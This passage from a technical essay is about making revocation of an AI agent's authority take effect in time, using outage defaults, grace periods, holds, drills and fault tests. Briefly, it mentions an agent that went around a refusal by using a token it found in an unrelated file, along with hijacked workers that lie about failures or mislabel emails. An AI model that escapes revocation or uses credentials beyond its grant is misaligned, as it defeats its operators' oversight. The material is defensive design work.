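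Google's first remedy was to divide Service Control into separate modules and make it fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. This is sensible for quotas, since a few hours of excess use probably costs Google far less than a global outage. But Service Control also checks authorization, and the report does not specify which checks will fail open. If the authorization check fails open, a revoked key could work again during the next outage. An engineer who copies this remedy should decide for each check whether it should fail open.

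Another of Google's remedies is to spread policy changes gradually in future, which leaves time to catch errors, but a revocation has to reach every service as soon as possible. The shop can send new policies to one service at a time and still send revocations to all of them immediately. A revocation message contains little more than a grant number, so it is easy to validate, and a service that receives a malformed one can discard it, raise an alert and keep working with its last valid data.

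### What each default costs the shop

Suppose the issuer is down for four hours a year, and the shop loses $5,000 for every hour its agent can't work. Failing closed then costs:

4 × $5,000 = $20,000 a year

Suppose also that the shop revokes authority twelve times a year, and that each revocation prevents $1 million in damage. If the shop fails open, a revocation during an outage has no effect. A year has 8,760 hours, so with revocations falling at random the expected damage is:

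12 × $1,000,000 × 4 / 8,760 ≈ $5,500 a year

Each hour of outage costs $5,000 if the shop fails closed and about $1,370 if it fails open, so failing closed looks almost four times as expensive. The length of the outages doesn't change which option is cheaper, because both costs are proportional to it.

The second figure is, if anything, too high. It is based on the assumption that a revocation during an outage prevents no harm, although the revocation would take effect once the issuer recovered. It also counts every revocation as worth $1 million, though many are routine. Langley reports that Google had hoped certificate authorities would separate important revocations from administrative ones, where nobody suspects a stolen key, but that this mostly didn't happen.

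The calculation depends on chance, however. An attacker who has hijacked the agent and can also knock out the issuer will do so when the head of finance revokes the agent's authority, or just before. One such attack costs the shop $1 million, which is 50 times the yearly cost of failing closed. If *q* is the chance of one in a given year, the two defaults cost the same when:

$5,500 + q × $1,000,000 = $20,000

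This gives a *q* of 1.45%, or one attack in about 69 years. If the shop thinks timed attacks are more likely than that, it should fail closed.

Attackers can also exploit a shop that fails closed. Suppose the shop expects someone to block its issuer for a full day once every ten years. Each attack would cost it $120,000, which adds $12,000 a year to the cost of failing closed. The break-even point then rises to about 2.7%, or one timed attack in 38 years. Blocking the issuer is also easier than a timed attack, because it doesn't require a hijacked agent.

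These probabilities are hard to estimate, and a modest change in them reverses the answer. Even without an attacker, a malfunctioning agent might overload the issuer and cause an outage just when its credentials need to be revoked. It's safer to look for a design that works tolerably well under either assumption.

### A grace period that ends

With a *grace period*, a service fails open for a short time after it loses contact with the issuer and then fails closed. Deochake's remedies for wrongful refusals include configurable grace periods and sending heartbeats by several routes.

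Suppose the shop's four hours of outage consist of one three-hour outage and four 15-minute outages. A 15-minute grace period covers all of the short outages and the first 15 minutes of the long one. The services then refuse requests for 2 hours and 45 minutes a year, which costs $13,750 instead of $20,000.

The price is a longer revocation lag when an attacker blocks the issuer:

worst revocation lag = token lifetime + grace period + clock error

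For price changes, the slow-case response takes 55 of the 60 minutes available. That leaves five minutes for the grace period and clock error combined, so a 15-minute grace period would be too long. The shop's workers can keep working through a 12-minute outage because they renew their tokens early, so they may not need a grace period.

A grace period differs from a longer token lifetime in that it lengthens the lag only while the issuer is unreachable. That advantage depends on how the shop builds it:

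- The service has to establish for itself that the issuer is down. A hijacked worker could falsely claim that it had been unable to renew its token.
- The period has to run from the last successful confirmation. If every failed check or restart began a new period, the service would fail open indefinitely.
- Grace must not apply to a grant that the service already knows someone has revoked.

### More than one issuer

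A second issuer reduces the need to choose a default. If two issuers are each down for four hours a year and fail independently, both are down at once for less than seven seconds a year on average.

Google's outage shows that separate copies of a service can still fail together. Service Control ran separately in each region, with its own local database, but every copy ran the same code and received the same faulty policy within seconds. The shop would gain little from a second issuer unless it updated the two at different times and ran them on separate infrastructure. It should also have a way to contact its staff that doesn't depend on either issuer. Google took about an hour to post its first notice to customers because the outage had taken down its status page too.

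Extra issuers can also reopen the revocation gap. If the head of finance revokes the agent's authority at one issuer and the payments service checks the other, the service may get an out-of-date approval. With three issuers, the shop can require two of them to record a revocation before it counts as complete, and require each service to check two before accepting a request. Any two issuers include at least one that has recorded the revocation, and the service refuses the request if either reports it. The shop can then lose one issuer and still revoke and confirm authority. If it loses two, the services again need a default for requests they cannot confirm.

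### Refuse by kind of action

The shop doesn't have to apply one default to everything the agent does. Suppose its engineers divide the $5,000 hourly loss and the $1 million in prevented damage among the five actions:

| Action | Lost per hour if refused | Damage a revocation prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | $4,200 | $50,000 |
| Change a price | $500 | $50,000 |
| Email a customer | $200 | $100,000 |
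| Pay a supplier | $100 | $300,000 |
| Delete a database | $0 | $500,000 |

The most damaging actions also cost the least to postpone. Suppliers can wait four hours for their money, and nobody needs to delete a database during an outage. If the shop allows reads and refuses everything else, the refusals cost $800 an hour, or $3,200 a year. Random revocations that fail to stop reads add about $270 to that.

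| Policy | Yearly cost, random outages | Damage if an attacker times one outage |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | $20,000 | $0 |
| Fail open | $5,500 | $1,000,000 |
| Reads continue, the rest stops | $3,500 | $50,000 |

The division is invented, but the pattern is probably common, because few businesses would fail if an irreversible action came a few hours late. With these figures, the mixed policy is cheaper than either simple default for random outages, and it prevents 95% of the damage from a timed attack.

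Price changes are a borderline case. The shop can reverse them for an hour, but an outage may last longer, so they can't safely continue throughout. Workers can keep preparing new prices in a draft catalog and publish them once the issuer is back. Payments and emails can wait in their queues, provided the services check authority again before releasing them. Santos-Grueiro allows missing evidence to cause a safe refusal but excludes any promise that the work will finish, so the shop needs its own process for retrying refused work.

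Reads should stay limited to the records of customers whose orders a worker is already handling. It would also be harder for a hijacked worker to pass those records on while outgoing email is held.

The services should tell the agent whether they are refusing because someone revoked its authority or because they can't reach the issuer. If they can't reach the issuer, the agent should try again after a random delay, so that the recovering issuer doesn't get too many requests at once, as Google's database did. An agent that gets only an unexplained error may look for another way in, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a token in an unrelated file. Staff may also be tempted to get around a refusal by switching off the check. The shop should decide beforehand who may override a refusal, for which actions and for how long.

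### Machines that can't simply stop

Refusing a command to a moving machine can leave it somewhere dangerous, unlike refusing a payment, which leaves the money where it was. A drone that loses its radio link, for example, still has to land, so operators program a *lost-link procedure* before takeoff. The drone might circle for a few minutes in case the link returns, then fly to a chosen point and land.

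For automated cars, a *minimal risk condition* is a stable stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low when the car can't finish its trip. Reaching it might involve leaving the traffic lane and parking. How low the risk must be is disputed. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has spent four years urging the committee behind the industry's standard definitions to set a minimum. In his view, if a car pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help when a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

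Smith was writing about San Francisco, where a substation fire on December 20, 2025 cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than the staff could answer them. Some cars waited where they were, and Fortune (2025) describes videos of other drivers swerving around cars stopped in the middle of an intersection.

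Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a fuller account. Lights began failing around noon, but there was no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

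The city's account is harsher. San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that officials at a March hearing described at least three cars that hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative had told the regulator of only a "small number of instances". The SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. It probably counted stops as cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's, since 63 is about 4% of 1,593.

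The cars still had permission to drive, but they were waiting for someone to confirm one action and stayed still by default while they waited. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and that they worked in smaller outages. A short wait is a reasonable precaution for one car at a dark traffic light, but it became a hazard when hundreds of cars met the same problem on the same evening.

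The shop would get a similar backlog if its services sent every unconfirmed payment to a person. At one payment a minute, 60 requests would arrive each hour. One employee who spent three minutes on each would handle 20 and leave 40 waiting. After a four-hour outage, 160 payments would be waiting, which is another eight hours' work. Smith suspects that handling such queues poorly makes delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so the order in which assistants freed them would have mattered.

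Waymo's main changes reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote operators. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark intersections with fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. In effect, Waymo has prepared a reduced mode for a foreseeable failure. Outsiders can't judge whether more staff would have been enough, because the company declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

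A car also can't depend on a remote assistant to reach its safe state. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could have received no help. The designer should therefore separate permission to carry out a task from permission to reach a safe state. Revoking a delivery drone's mission should stop it from visiting the next customer but leave it able to fly home and land. The permission to reach a safe state should be narrow and stored on board before departure. If an attacker may have hijacked the mission software, a separate controller should land the drone.

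Even a safe state can be useful to an attacker. Someone who jams a drone's radio link can trigger the lost-link procedure at will, and may know where the drone will land. Designers can make jamming less attractive by choosing a guarded landing place and by letting the drone continue for a while before it starts the procedure.

### When a person hasn't answered yet

Confirmation may also be missing because the person who must give it is still deciding. Burak Oktenli discusses this problem for weapons in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. US policy requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Oktenli argues that if an autonomous system acts by default while someone reviews its actions, anything it finishes before that person can intervene happened without authority, and the commander is responsible for a result they never decided on.

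He would reverse the default for high-stakes actions, so that the system waits for a fixed period and aborts if authorization doesn't arrive. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce this, because an adversary can manipulate a model into ignoring its own limits. The system's autonomy would depend on what an action could harm. It might collect sensor data or change position without approval, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval.

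Oktenli answers two objections. The first is that waiting for humans gives an advantage in speed to an enemy who won't wait. He agrees that slowing everything to human speed would be a mistake, and requires the wait only for actions with grave consequences. The second is that such controls hold back innovation. He replies that commanders won't use a system in a serious fight unless they can limit what it does.

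His article leaves harder objections open. Inaction can be dangerous, since a system that defends a ship against an incoming missile may have only seconds to fire, and aborting could get the crew killed. An enemy who jams the link could also prevent every strike that needs approval, much as an attacker who blocks the issuer can close the shop. And a reviewer who faces hundreds of requests, each with a deadline, may start approving them unread. Oktenli reports no trials that would show how often these problems arise. His rule is much more convincing for attacks that a commander can postpone than for defense against an attack already under way.

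The shop can still hold supplier payments for an hour and then release them if no one objects, although the rule, applied literally, would forbid this. The head of finance has given the agent standing authority to pay invoices, which a reviewer's silence doesn't remove, and the payments service confirms that grant before it releases the money. If the issuer doesn't respond when the hour ends, the service can't confirm that the grant still exists, so it should extend the hold until it can.

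## Assemble the design and test that revocation arrives in time

The shop now has a setting for each of the agent's five actions. The caps and the five-minute approval are assumed values that leave room for normal work. For example, paying one $400 invoice a minute comes to $24,000 an hour, below the $30,000 cap.

| Action | Credential | Cap | Deciding check | Hold | If the issuer can't be reached | Worst case |
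|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a price | 15-minute token | 20% a day per price | Price service, on publishing the catalog | None, but orders ship after an hour | Draft now, publish later | Response in 55 min, deadline 60 |
| Pay a supplier | Token under a minute old, then a 300 ms reservation | $30,000 an hour for all workers | Payments service, on releasing the money | 1 hour, or 1 day for a new bank account | Extend the hold | $30,000 for each hour the response outlasts the hold |
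| Email a customer | 15-minute token | 500 unheld emails a day | Email gateway, on release | 1 hour, none for password resets | Keep in the queue | 500 unheld emails a day, plus held ones if the response takes over an hour |
| Read a customer record | 15-minute token | Customers in the worker's open tasks | Record service, on each read | None on reads, 1 hour on files and emails made from them | Keep serving those records | Every record in those tasks |
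| Delete a database | One-use approval, valid 5 min | One named database | Database service, in the same step | 7 days before the data goes | Refuse | One mistaken approval, reversible for 7 days |

When a payment's hold ends, the payments service gets a fresh reservation from the issuer before it releases the money. The email gateway uses fixed templates to decide which emails skip the hold, because a hijacked worker could label any email a password reset.

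### Which settings carry the protection

A setting is essential if the shop would miss a deadline without it. For prices, the essential setting is the token lifetime, since one-hour tokens would miss the deadline. Payments and most emails depend on the hold and on the check at its end. Deletions depend on a person's approval, and the seven-day delay helps if that person approves the wrong deletion.

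Caps only limit the loss, and so do revocation notices, because the price deadline holds even if no notice arrives. The design does not stop a hijacked worker from reading a record that belongs to its task.

The price figure is based on the shop detecting a problem and deciding to revoke within 40 minutes. About one problem in twenty will take longer. A revocation drill can't reveal these delays because the tester decides when to revoke, so the shop has to measure detection separately.

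### Revoke under load

A drill measures the revocation lag:

1. List every service that accepts the agent's credentials, and write down the longest acceptable lag for each.
2. Create a test grant that covers invented customers, a test supplier and a spare database. Start ten scripted workers at full speed. Each request carries its own number and the grant's number.
3. Confirm that the requests succeed.
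4. Revoke the grant and record the time.
5. Keep sending until the longest token and the longest hold have run out, ignoring every refusal.
6. In each service's own records, find the last effect under the test grant. Subtract the time of the revocation from the time of that effect.

Suppose an engineer revokes the grant at 10:05:00. The issuer confirms this one second later, and the price service refuses its first request at 10:05:20. But one of the service's servers never receives the notice and accepts a final price change at 10:17:40. The lag is 12 minutes and 40 seconds, though an engineer who stopped measuring at the first refusal would have reported 20 seconds.

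In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan used a similar method to test agent toolkits. He defined failure before each test and logged each effect at the point where the tool could no longer undo it. His results also show that a pass may not hold when the same tool runs differently. In several Python toolkits, a tool written as an asynchronous function stopped cleanly when he canceled the run, but the same tool on a separate thread finished its action after the toolkit had reported the cancellation. The shop should therefore test each tool in the form it uses in production.

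A pending approval may not hold back actions scheduled alongside it. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one step that waits for a person's approval. All 577 actions scheduled alongside that step ran while the approval was still pending, and none of the 331 scheduled for later steps did. A drill that runs one action at a time would not expose this failure.

The drill also has to include revoking just after the workers have renewed their tokens, which is the worst moment. The shop should run half the drills with notices blocked, since otherwise a fast notice hides whether expiry works. It should report the two halves separately, with the number of runs, the median and the maximum for each. If 55 of 59 drills end within 20 seconds and four take 14 minutes, the median is at most 20 seconds, but the shop has to plan for 14 minutes.

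### Seven faults to add

The shop should then repeat the drill with these faults, one at a time.

| Fault | How to cause it | Sign of failure in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation between check and commit | Obtain a reservation, revoke the grant, wait one second and submit the payment | The payments service accepts a reservation more than 310 ms old |
| Worker paused beyond its lease | Freeze a worker until another has taken its lease and written a price, then resume it | A write numbered 33 follows a write numbered 34 |
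| Wrong clock | Set the price service's clock five minutes slow and block notices | Price changes continue for up to 20 minutes, with no clock alert |
| Unreachable issuer | Block the payments service's connection to the issuer | A timeout, then a released payment with the same request number |
| Cut-off sub-agent | Disconnect a worker's helper from the agent and the issuer, then revoke the agent's grant | A service accepts the helper's calls after its token should have expired |
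| Full queue | Queue 10,000 jobs, revoke the grant and let the queue drain | Jobs with the old grant number end as "done" instead of "refused" |
| Forgotten standing key | Have a colleague create a key under the grant without telling the tester, then use it after the revocation | The issuer creates a new token after the revocation, from a key missing from its revocation record |

The slow clock is easy to overlook because the price service's own log will show every change as made before the token expired, so the tester has to compare the log with a clock outside the service. In the full-queue test, the tester should also check when the revocation notice arrived. If notices share a queue with ordinary jobs, a notice may wait behind all 10,000 jobs.

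Logs need to record refused requests in as much detail as successful ones. Leon found that Google's console puts requests made with any deleted key under a single label, "apikey:UNKNOWN". An investigator who sees refused requests there can't tell whether an attacker is still trying the leaked key or an old program is using a different deleted key.

An empty log doesn't count as a pass, because a crashed worker also leaves one. When Liu and colleagues ran an AI agent against working revocation, the agent made no further calls in three of 20 runs, which they recorded as "no exposure" rather than as successes. Scripted workers that ignore refusals avoid this problem.

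### Where to run the drill

Certificate authorities must already rehearse revocation. A 2025 CA/Browser Forum ballot required them to keep a plan for revoking many certificates at once and to test it every year. *CA/Mass Revocation Events*, guidance from Firefox maker Mozilla, set a deadline of September 1, 2025 for having such a plan ready.

Realistic tests can harm customers. In *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of proposed changes to Mozilla's policy, one certificate authority objected to revoking working customer certificates just as a test, because its contracts didn't allow for that. Mozilla offers a template that lets authorities use simulations, controlled test environments or tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through the steps.

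A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may order a revocation, but it can't measure how long the revocation takes to work. Live testing is easier for the shop than for a certificate authority, because the shop can revoke a test grant on its live services without affecting real work. It should test more disruptive faults, such as wrong clocks, on a copy of the system.

### How long cloud providers take

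If the shop relies on a cloud provider's permission system, it can measure that system's delay but can't shorten it. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes to take effect, but can take seven minutes or longer. At full speed, the shop's workers could make 24,000 calls in two minutes and 84,000 in seven.

Group membership changes typically take several minutes to take effect and can take hours. Removing a member is generally slower than adding one, and changes to nested groups take even longer. If the head of finance ended the agent's price authority by removing it from a group, the change might take longer than the 20 minutes the price deadline leaves, so she should change the policy directly.

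AWS separates the part of its permission service that records changes from the part that allows or denies requests. An administrator who changes a policy and immediately reads it back will see the new version, but the service may keep applying the old one for several seconds or longer, so reading a policy back doesn't show that anyone has lost access. For AWS's encryption key service, *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* says changes typically take effect within a few seconds but sometimes take several minutes.

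| Change | Provider's own figure | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 min, possibly 7 or longer | – |
| Google Cloud group membership | Typically several minutes, possibly hours or longer | – |
| Deleted Google API key | Immediate, according to the deletion dialog | 8 to 23 min, by Leon |
| AWS permissions | Several seconds or longer | About 4 s for deleted access keys, by Agavriloae |
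| AWS encryption keys | Typically under a few seconds, sometimes several minutes | – |
| Microsoft revocation notices | Near real time, at most 15 min | 10 s to 5 min in most tests, by ERNW |

Only Microsoft gives a usable upper limit. An engineer can't design around "or longer", and a few trials can't establish a maximum. Leon advises customers to assume that a deleted Google API key works for 30 minutes, which is seven minutes longer than in his slowest trial. That margin is sensible, but Google doesn't guarantee that the key will stop working by then. Where a provider offers credentials that expire, the shop should use their lifetime as the worst case and the propagation figures only to estimate the usual delay.

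### The outcome contract

Liu and colleagues propose an *outcome contract*, which sets out the evidence an operator needs before declaring a revocation complete. The contract divides revocation into six stages. A gateway here is an enforcement point in front of a tool.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has stored a signed notice in its queue |
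| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the old authority and issued a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has come through any gateway during a set observation period |

The revocation is complete only if:

C0 holds, and C4 and C5 hold for every gateway

C1 to C3 help an operator find where a notice got stuck, but they can't establish that revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues prove this with two cases that have identical records up to C3. In the first, every gateway refuses the agent. In the second, the last connection to one gateway fails and a forbidden call goes through. A program that reads only those records must return the same result for both cases, so if it returns "complete", it is wrong about the second.

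A monitor applies the contract. Before the test starts, the operator fixes the list of gateways, the calls to watch and the length of the observation period. The monitor then reports completion, partial enforcement, insufficient evidence or a violation. A receipt that arrives late doesn't erase a violation, and nobody can close the observation period early.

The main experiment, in which 112 of 225 calls went through despite a stored notice, used 16 machines on Amazon's cloud, eight of them gateways. The researchers counted effects by inspecting the files and database records directly instead of relying on the gateways' replies. The same failure appeared when they replaced their own gateway checks with OPA, a widely used policy engine, so it wasn't specific to their code.

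The monitor gave the expected result in all 14 of its own fault tests, though the researchers chose both the cases and the correct answers. Eight of the tests checked its verdicts, and the revocation was complete in only one of those eight. Treating C3 as proof of completion would have been wrong in the other seven. Treating the gateways' receipts at C4 as proof would have been wrong in five, for instance where a call had already gone through.

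In a separate simulation of 1,000 gateways, they compared ten ways of spreading a revocation while an attacker blocked the direct notices to some gateways. With 20% blocked, a design that also let gateways get missing notices from one another and from a shared log accepted 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for checking a log every ten seconds. With half the notices blocked, the first design still accepted only 1.7, but it failed the researchers' test because it used 9.5 messages per gateway, over their limit of 8.1. The shop has only a handful of services, so it could easily handle the extra messages.

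For the shop, C5 means comparing the payments service's records with the bank statement, and the email gateway's records with the delivery company's. The observation period for payments has to be longer than the hold, because a ten-minute period would miss a payment due to go out after an hour.

### What a reviewer should accept

Mozilla requires certificate authorities to have an outsider assess their plans. The assessor needn't be a licensed auditor but must be independent of the authority's operations, and should see evidence of the test procedures, timelines, results and any repairs. This is a good model for reviewing an agent.

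A reviewer of the shop's design should ask for:

- the list of services and the acceptable lag for each, with proof that the shop wrote both down before the drill
- the raw records of effects from every service, including the successful calls before the revocation
- the results of every run, including failed ones, with the maximum for each service
- the result of each added fault, and a repeat of any test that led to a repair

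The issuer's confirmation, a screenshot of the new policy and the agent's own report that it has stopped are too weak as evidence that revocation has taken effect. The reviewer can also pick one refused call and trace it from the person who granted the authority to the service that refused it. Surapani and colleagues do this for example systems in their review of agent authorization. If the records don't link these steps, the shop will have the same difficulty tracing a call after a real incident.

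### Paths missing from the inventory

Suppose the shop's list has 12 ways for the agent to cause an effect, and all 12 pass 59 drills. Another thousand drills would reduce uncertainty about the timing of those 12 paths but would not test an unlisted one, such as the nightly script that Zhu and Wang's procedure misses. Liu and colleagues' monitor has the same limit.

One overlooked credential can undo the rest of a revocation. A break-in at Trivy, a security scanner from the company Aqua Security, became public on March 1, 2026. According to the security company Mondoo, Trivy's maintainers took a few days to replace their credentials and didn't revoke all the old ones at once. On March 19 an attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool to malware. Aqua Security (2026) attributes the attack to "incomplete early containment" and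 the later reuse of access. The exact route is uncertain, but Mondoo suggests the attacker may have used an old token that still worked to steal the new credentials. The shop can avoid this risk by revoking every old credential before it issues any replacements.

The shop can look for missing paths by working backward from effects. Every payment on the bank statement, every email the delivery company sent and every change in the database should match a decision at a listed enforcement point. A payment without a match took a path that bypasses the check. The shop should also compare the credentials in its providers' usage logs with its own inventory.

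An agent's memory needs a different test. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a way to check whether a record marked as revoked in a memory system still turns up in an ordinary search and still determines what the agent does. Suppose the shop withdraws a rule that allows refunds without a receipt, but the agent finds the old rule in its memory and follows it. A credential drill would not reveal the problem, because the agent's permission to issue refunds is still valid. To block the refund, the refund service would have to check the current rule itself.

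Working backward from effects can't find a path that nobody has used yet. A standing key that has been idle for a year doesn't appear in usage logs, so the shop also has to ask each provider for a list of all its keys, used or not. It should repeat the drill whenever that list changes or someone connects a new service.
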